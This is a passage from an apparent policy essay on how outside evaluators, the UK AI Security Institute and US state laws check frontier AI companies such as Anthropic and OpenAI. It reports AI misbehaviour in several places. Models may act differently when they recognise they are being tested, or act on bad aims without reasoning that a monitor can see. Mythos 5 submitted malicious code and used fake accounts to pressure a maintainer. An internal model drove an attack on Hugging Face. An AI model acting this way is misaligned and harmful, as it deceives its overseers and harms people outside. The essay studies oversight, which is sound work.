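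METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the evaluators tested this argument. They listed the assumptions their verdict would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm them. They also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. Direct questions like these make it harder to mislead an evaluator by omission, because the company would have to give a false answer instead of just leaving out a document. METR published the checklist but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

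Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to cut. METR found that the cuts were small, that the company had marked each one in the text, and that the stated reasons were sound. Only two cuts affected METR's assessment of the report's claims. One removed an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and the other removed details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that the details should stay private, but recommended that Anthropic summarize them. The company then told readers that METR had seen the estimate.

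METR accepted that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might act on bad aims "instinctually", without writing down reasoning that a monitor could read. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 problems with Anthropic's report, and the final version listed 12, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The fixes presumably improved the report, but a reader who missed the footnote giving these numbers would think Anthropic's original argument had been better than it was.

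METR dealt with this problem in its next two reviews. Each time, it published one version that reviewed Anthropic's report as METR first received it and another that took account of later changes, and it recommended that readers use the first.

The March review concerned a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR worried that the model might recognize when Anthropic was testing it and behave better than usual. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It could also draw on its own measurements of how long a software task the model could complete (METR, 2026).

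Those weeks of use provided good evidence that anyone could see, but only because people had already faced whatever risk there was. Such evidence is also unavailable for a model that a company uses only internally.

In May METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of a model being able to automate research and development in any field. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the summary counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before automating it completely.

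METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. As a skilled intermediary, METR could show that Anthropic had reached a reasonable conclusion by a poor argument. A member of the public who knew only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed that finding, which was more useful than the agreement.

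The May review also shows that a company can avoid questions about redaction by leaving sensitive evidence out of a report from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. Anthropic had never put this evidence in the report, so METR had no specific cuts to comment on, and it didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold the material.

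### October 2026: a low risk and a weak case

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long. According to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it covered three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the sections on the first two separately.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its assessment would have detected the risk if it had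 been higher.

This is much less reassuring than the word "low" suggests. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, the verdict will no longer hold as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues also found that the private report contained examples, missing from the public one, that made Anthropic's monitoring of its models look weaker. Someone who had carefully read all the public evidence would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. METR could warn readers of this without describing the examples, which is probably the most useful thing an intermediary can do when it can't show people the evidence.

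METR wrote the review under restrictive terms that it had agreed to before Anthropic's announcement about independent evaluators. The team used only Anthropic's internal report, so it could assess the company's reasoning but could do little to check the facts. Anthropic could also cut any part of the review or stop METR from publishing it. Jurkovic and colleagues said Anthropic cut nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

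Anthropic deserves some credit for letting such a critical review appear. But a veto can have an effect even if nobody uses it, because reviewers may soften a draft to avoid one. Readers also see only the reviews that a company with a veto allows, and if Anthropic had blocked this one, the public might never have known that METR had written it.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

In May, METR objected that AI might speed up research before taking it over. That possibility became the subject of METR's largest project at Anthropic. If models help build their successors, each new generation may arrive sooner, leaving less time to test it. Outsiders may also fall further behind, because they usually learn about a model only when the company releases it.

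Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. The internal version was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The company's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the internal version implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

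The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the question from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Brinsa reports that METR controlled its methods and conclusions and got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

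In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence came from an index that combines a model's scores on many standard tests. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

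The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analytical choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. The usual method may understate how well Anthropic's earlier models performed, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do. The tests are also becoming too easy to distinguish the best models.

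METR then asked how much of the speedup came from AI. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading of this guess, if the pace had doubled, other changes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate.

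Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the staff were right, an experiment that is quick to set up may still have to wait for a long training run, and many quick experiments lead nowhere.

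METR applied these findings to the risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff who had investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, went further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Cotra compared the assessment with Anthropic's safety policy and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

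### What readers can check

Anthropic allowed METR to state its main conclusions about risk, but METR wrote that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. Some of the cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what had been removed.

In its redaction summary statement for the OpenAI investigation, METR said that the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In the November statement, METR said that important material had been removed. This makes its earlier assurance somewhat more believable, since METR was evidently willing to report such cuts.

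METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (better methods that get more out of the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The cuts affect each of METR's main conclusions differently.

| Conclusion | What readers can examine | What they have to take on trust |
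|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | The index estimates and how they change with the method | The intermediate measures and the estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI causes most of the speedup | Researchers' comments, poll results and METR's stated doubts | Some of the evidence METR used to compare explanations, and any figures for separate stages of training |
| AI may soon do more of the work by itself | A general account of early "signs of life" | Details of the bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models |

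Readers can check the first conclusion more fully than the others, but still only in part. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump in ability and otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting acceleration, but only Anthropic can test them. METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews, and didn't ask to use the unreleased models.

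The public therefore relies on METR's judgment, which relied on Anthropic's scores. Nothing suggests that the scores were false, and questioning the researchers who produced them would have given METR some chance to notice an error. But this is a weaker check than the one in Gujarat, where other engineers repeated the measurements.

A sceptic who thinks the true speedup is only 1.2 can point out that METR's own range of estimates starts at 1.1. METR can answer that it has seen other evidence, but it can't show her most of it, so she has to decide how much to trust METR. Voters had the same difficulty when Wyden warned them about the secret interpretation of the Patriot Act.

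The full evidence might not settle the argument. METR said that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. This ambiguity is also a reason for more people to see the removed material. One competent reader may be enough when evidence is clear, but other experts might interpret ambiguous evidence differently, and METR's own team wasn't unanimous.

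Anthropic also controlled what METR investigated. The original plan included checking how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Outsiders had good reason to want the answer, since a company can easily say that safety is a priority and nobody else can see how it uses its computing power.

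METR disclosed the change and a conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### The argument over terms

While METR was working on the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei named METR as an example, compared the idea to the supervisors who work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to it immediately.

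Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked in a shared research centre with some of them. Gyges also argued that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

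Gyges wrote before METR published its harshest reviews, which are evidence against the suggestion that METR was too close to Anthropic to criticize it. But the objection about METR's authority remains. A bank supervisor usually works for a public authority with legal powers, and a bank can't end the supervision just because it dislikes the findings. METR has no comparable power over Anthropic, which could stop working with it.

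Two days after Gyges's article, a group that promotes outside evaluation published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a member of METR's policy staff, all in a personal capacity. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent and have full editorial control, and no reward may depend on their findings.
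- Companies should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies must not retaliate against unwelcome findings, and evaluators need funding that will continue if they publish some.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do similar risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' and other outsiders' data.

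The third condition allows redaction only temporarily and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Much of what Anthropic removed from the November assessment could arguably count as intellectual property, so the time limit might have made the biggest difference, because readers would have known that the evidence would eventually appear.

Some signatories run organisations that evaluate AI models, so they stand to gain if companies admit more evaluators, though that doesn't make the conditions unreasonable. The signatories also wrote that embedded evaluators should add to public transparency, not replace it.

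Anthropic described its own terms on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company had given six METR employees equipment and office space. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, adds that they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and that the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Apollo has less freedom to talk to OpenAI's staff.

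The new terms also removed the veto. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a cut is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was cut.

These are clear improvements on the terms of the October review. But Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from the November assessment, which METR had begun in August. It's uncertain whether readers would have seen much more under the new terms. An estimate of algorithmic progress might fall outside the new categories, or Anthropic might argue that it reveals how the company designs its models. The first major assessment under the October terms should show how narrow the categories are in practice.

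Anthropic also expects evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models, to own no shares in the company they evaluate, and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but it says AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them for evaluations, research and engineering. METR would probably survive losing Anthropic's support, but it couldn't do this kind of assessment without Anthropic's permission.

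Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face. With several evaluators, a shared outlook or a single friendship would be less likely to distort the overall assessment, particularly if the evaluators examined the same questions and could publish their disagreements. If each examined a different risk, they would not be checking each other's work.

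Cotra (2026) raises a more basic problem in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. The companies don't make standardized claims about this that an auditor could confirm or refute.

This is the most important difference from Gujarat, where auditors had legal limits to test against. When METR says a risk is low, it gives an expert opinion on a question other experts would answer differently. Readers need to see the reasons for that opinion much more than the workings of a chimney test.

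Anthropic's defence of its redactions is still partly persuasive. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it could harm the people METR is trying to inform. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Both motives would produce the same cuts, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

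### How much the published disagreements prove

METR's criticisms are fairly good evidence that it reached its own conclusions, since an evaluator that only wanted to keep its access could have written milder reviews. The criticisms were specific, and some contradicted Anthropic's public position. In May METR found a counting error and rejected the company's argument. In November it thought Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold, though Anthropic's report suggested otherwise.

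In all five reviews, METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the immediate risk was low. The obvious explanation is that the risk was low. METR gave reasons each time, and no catastrophe has proved it wrong. But METR also depends on Anthropic for access, and might find it easier to criticize a report's reasoning than to tell the company that its models are too dangerous to use. Readers can't tell from the reviews which explanation is right.

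The reviews also came too late for anyone exposed to the risk to refuse it. The public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks before METR finished its March review, and the November verdict covered models that Anthropic had in July. A warning published in November might influence how people treat the next model, but it couldn't affect what had happened since July.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting to get the assessment at all. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could let elected representatives see the full evidence without making it public.

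Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions and asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads the company in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

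Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the committee could read the material in confidence, so the reason for not publishing it didn't justify withholding it from the committee, and asked for a copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, the committee's members will be able to judge METR's conclusions for themselves, but, like the senators who knew about the telephone records, they won't be able to tell their constituents what they have read.

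## The UK AI Security Institute and laws that require AI audits

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own evaluators and can stop working with them. A public body might avoid that weakness because its authority comes from voters, not from the company it checks. Britain has such a body, the AI Security Institute, but it still depends on companies to give it access to their models. Three American states have gone further and legally require some disclosure or an outside audit.

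### What the institute tests and publishes

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. The institute is part of a government department and calls itself the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. Its staff study what the most capable models can do, test ways of reducing the risks, and work with other governments. They can't license a model or stop a company from releasing one.

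OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have voluntarily let the institute test models before release. The institute can also run tests that ordinary customers can't. Its hardest hacking test so far uses a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it built without deliberately planting a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, still broke in. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the models' cyber safeguards were switched off, so the results show what an attacker might gain by getting round the safeguards rather than what the public versions would do. A customer whose requests are refused can't find out what the model could do without those safeguards.

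The institute published this result on 1 December, after OpenAI had released both models. Other findings reach the public only as totals. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Some details have to stay private until the developer has fixed the vulnerability, but the total doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were or whether developers fixed them.

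The institute can also warn the government directly. In a four-page letter dated 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it was highly uncertain about this. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that Burnham read the passage to a committee of MPs the next day. He published the letter that afternoon. The letter also described "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

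This was a clear warning to someone with the power to act, and the public could read it within a day. But the passages Burnham read out were about AI in general. A warning about one company's unreleased model would be harder to publish, and a prime minister could keep it inside the government.

Testing dangerous models can also create risks. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how, during the institute's tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute therefore imposed a risk on the maintainer. It says nobody came to harm and has published a report on the incident.

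### The White House request of September 2026

In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British testers. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic had never before left them out of its pre-release tests. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

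Two days later, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and justified the policy by saying "they're American companies".

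Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Anthropic had said when it announced Mythos 5.1 that only some US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. It is less clear how far OpenAI complied.

The security argument is reasonable up to a point. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could do a lot of damage if it leaked, and a government might want to fix its own systems first. But Britain has systems to fix too, and testing the model later gives its officials less time to learn what they need to defend against.

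The White House reversed its decision on 11 October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to reports summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute regained access after 17 days, which matches the time since Politico's report. The institute probably went longer without access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already withheld by 9 September.

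Butcher calls the White House's instruction an order, while Politico described it as a request. The companies had good reason to comply either way. Stan notes that earlier in the year the American government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was also dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

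People in Britain were therefore relying on an intermediary whose access a foreign government could suspend. They can vote out a British government that runs the institute badly, but not an American one that suspends its access. Axios reported in May 2026 (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that the American government had its own testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its officials may well have tested the new models competently, but they were answerable to Americans rather than to people in Britain.

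Most people lack even this much protection. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Elsewhere, people can suffer an AI-assisted cyberattack even though no public body of their own has tested the model used in it.

British ministers could ask Parliament to make access compulsory. The day before Politico's report, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne in a letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Byrne's committee later asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment. In October Narayan planned to tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches, but only for companies that run critical infrastructure. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published in November, listed ten gaps in British policy, including no statutory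 powers to obtain models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and no power to stop dangerous activity.

Parliament could forbid companies to sell a model in Britain until the institute has tested it, but such a law might not have helped in September, because Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there. If the White House told a company to withhold a model from the institute, and the company wanted to sell that model in Britain, it would have to defy one government or delay the British launch. The law would be most useful when a company's own reluctance was the only obstacle to testing.

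### Disclosure and audit laws in three states

American states have more direct power over the leading developers, several of which are based in California. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they know most about the risks, but makes them disclose evidence that government bodies can use to check their claims.

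Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They can redact it to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

SB 53 most resembles the earlier cases in its rules on models that a company uses internally. These models can be dangerous even though customers never see them, and one of them carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It must do this every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public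 records law.

The office therefore learns things the public can't, but it learns them from the company, much as hospital boards relied on Northfield's brochure. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require an independent check of the assessment.

The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to make a required disclosure, misleads people about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. But admitting that a risk is high isn't a violation, so a developer could send the office an alarming summary and carry on unless its own framework required it to act.

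New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company covered. Like SB 53, the act requires companies to disclose more but not to hire an auditor.

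Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law, SB 315, requires the audits to begin in 2028. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for such laws, says that SB 315 also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. Auditors with a legal right of access would depend less on a company's goodwill than METR does.

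However, the developer must arrange the audit, so it will probably choose and pay the auditor. Gujarat's old rules had the same weakness. Illinois could follow Gujarat's reform by assigning auditors and paying other experts to repeat some of their tests. Publication also lets outsiders criticise a weak audit, provided the company hasn't removed the evidence they would need.

Other states are working on rules for who may be an auditor. California has passed two more laws, one to develop standards for AI auditors and another to create a public register and ban unregistered people from offering AI audits. Virginia has told a state commission to propose a licensing system. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire auditors, so the state could usefully adopt an audit requirement like the one in Illinois. Illinois will require audits in a field with few agreed standards, and it could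 usefully adopt rules for auditors like California's.

### The White House accord

At the federal level, companies have made promises instead. Six signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. In the accord, which gave no deadlines, they agreed to monitor the risks of their models, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

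The AI companies agreed on some deadlines in early December, after meeting the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to have an internal safety-monitoring team, an external auditor, and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold their first board reviews by then too. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the commitments remain voluntary.

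A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic already work with outside evaluators and might argue that they have met it.

The accord also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls, agrees to examine only part of the system and then issues a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the objection is still a good one because nothing in the accord would rule out the firm in the example.

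The table compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who picks and pays the checker | What the checker may see | Who reads the result | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | The British government | What companies choose to share | Developers and ministers, and sometimes the public | A warning, but no power to stop a model |
| California, SB 53 | The state funds its own office; no auditor required | The developer's summaries and incident reports | The office; the public reads the framework | Penalties for breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
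| New York, RAISE Act | The state oversees developers; no auditor required | Safety frameworks and incident reports | State officials; the public reads the framework | Fines for breaking the law |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Apparently the developer | What the law's access rules cover | The public, under the law's publication rules | A published record of the problem |
| White House accord | The developer | What the developer agrees to | A committee of the developer's board | Whatever the company decides |

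### What public authority adds

Elected officials created the British institute and the state laws, so both have some tie to the people exposed to the risk. For example, on 13 October the same House of Commons committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with the institute, and then heard from the institute itself (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). METR has no similar obligation to answer to anyone's representatives.

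The UK AI Security Institute is evidence that governments can attract enough experts, which critics of public oversight often doubt. It has recruited leading specialists despite paying less than private companies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and several other national institutes use its testing software. However, Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded body of its kind in the world, so a state emergency office may not be able to recruit such specialists. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

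The same few people also tend to advise governments, companies and evaluators. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Frequent moves between companies and their overseers raise the risk of capture, although none of this suggests that anyone acted improperly, and the emergency office needs people who understand its new job.

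Political pressure is a more serious problem for the institute. The White House interrupted its work without influencing any of its staff. Its own government could also press it to be tactful, since Britain wants models to be safe but also wants good relations with the country that makes most of them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path. The institute's letter to Burnham shows that it can still deliver unwelcome news, at least about the general direction of AI.

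Some proposals would give the institute more aims to balance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it help British firms that test and certify AI, an industry the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. This could produce more good auditors, but an institute that helps these firms win business might hesitate to tell the public when one of them does a poor audit.

Confidentiality is the hardest objection to answer. If a summary sent to California's emergency office described a serious danger, residents would be in much the same position as Wyden's voters. But SB 53 is a public law, so anyone can find out what kind of information the office receives, from whom and how often. Americans had no such information about the telephone programme. Of the arrangements for overseeing AI so far, this one comes closest to having the public's consent, at least in California.

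Voters who supported SB 53 agreed to have a state office receive summaries, but nobody asked them what level of risk they would tolerate. Under the law, each developer decides in its own framework how much danger is acceptable. In Britain, the first gap on the committee's list is the failure to define harms and acceptable risks. People in other states and countries had no vote on SB 53, although the same models can affect them.

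In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and the other sponsors of the three state laws wrote that AI would probably move faster than governments could. They still wanted stronger laws, but thought legislation alone would be too slow, so they urged the companies to agree immediately to jointly limit the pace of development, with terms that third parties could independently verify.

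## What an AI auditor must be able to verify: Google's double-blind test

A third party would need complete as well as correct evidence to verify the limits that the state laws' sponsors wanted, because it could confirm every document it received and still miss a danger that those documents left out.

Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, but Iraq was hiding a weapons programme from it. Newspapers had speculated about secret work, but the IAEA's bulletin says that "no hard information was available". The UN ceasefire resolution of April 1991 gave inspectors much wider powers, which one of them calls "dream conditions for verification" in an oral history from PNNL, an American national laboratory. Even then, Iraq denied any weapons work until that October, during the seventh inspection, according to the Federation of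 American Scientists. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* explains that the discovery led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. Where a state has fully implemented the protocol, the IAEA can draw conclusions about undeclared as well as declared material. For 78 states without it in 2006, the agency concluded only that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", according to a statement on the Acronym Institute's website.

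An AI company's declared material is the models, records and test results it shows the auditor. The equivalent of Iraq's hidden programme would be a powerful model that the company uses internally and doesn't mention.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four levels of assurance so that readers of an audit would know what it could have missed. Brundage runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. Some co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if audits became common.

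| Level | What the auditor can see | Time | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and paperwork | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| Moderate | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, records of computing power, and staff in several departments | Months | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
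| High | All models, training data and internal messages about safety, with authority to examine anything | Several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| Very high | Everything, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and selective disclosure | Entirely new ways of cheating |

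An auditor giving limited assurance mostly trusts the company's formal statements. For moderate assurance, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, and so could notice if the company had reported only favourable results. High assurance also requires someone other than the company to pay for the audit. Very high assurance is meant to convince a reader who assumes the company will cheat whenever it can, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms treaty.

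They estimate that limited assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that moderate assurance would start at about $1 million, though they call their estimates very uncertain. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called limited assurance "the peak of current practices". They recommended it as the minimum for the most capable AI, and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought high assurance might be possible by early 2027 and very high assurance by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic had some features of moderate assurance, such as staff interviews.

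Even a careful audit of one system can lead to wrong conclusions about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe several ways it can happen. A company may control its best-known product well while its staff use a riskier model with wider permissions. It may change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so the result no longer applies. Or it may protect its public product but store the model carelessly, so a thief could run it without any safeguards. An audit of OpenAI's public products alone would have missed the internal model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

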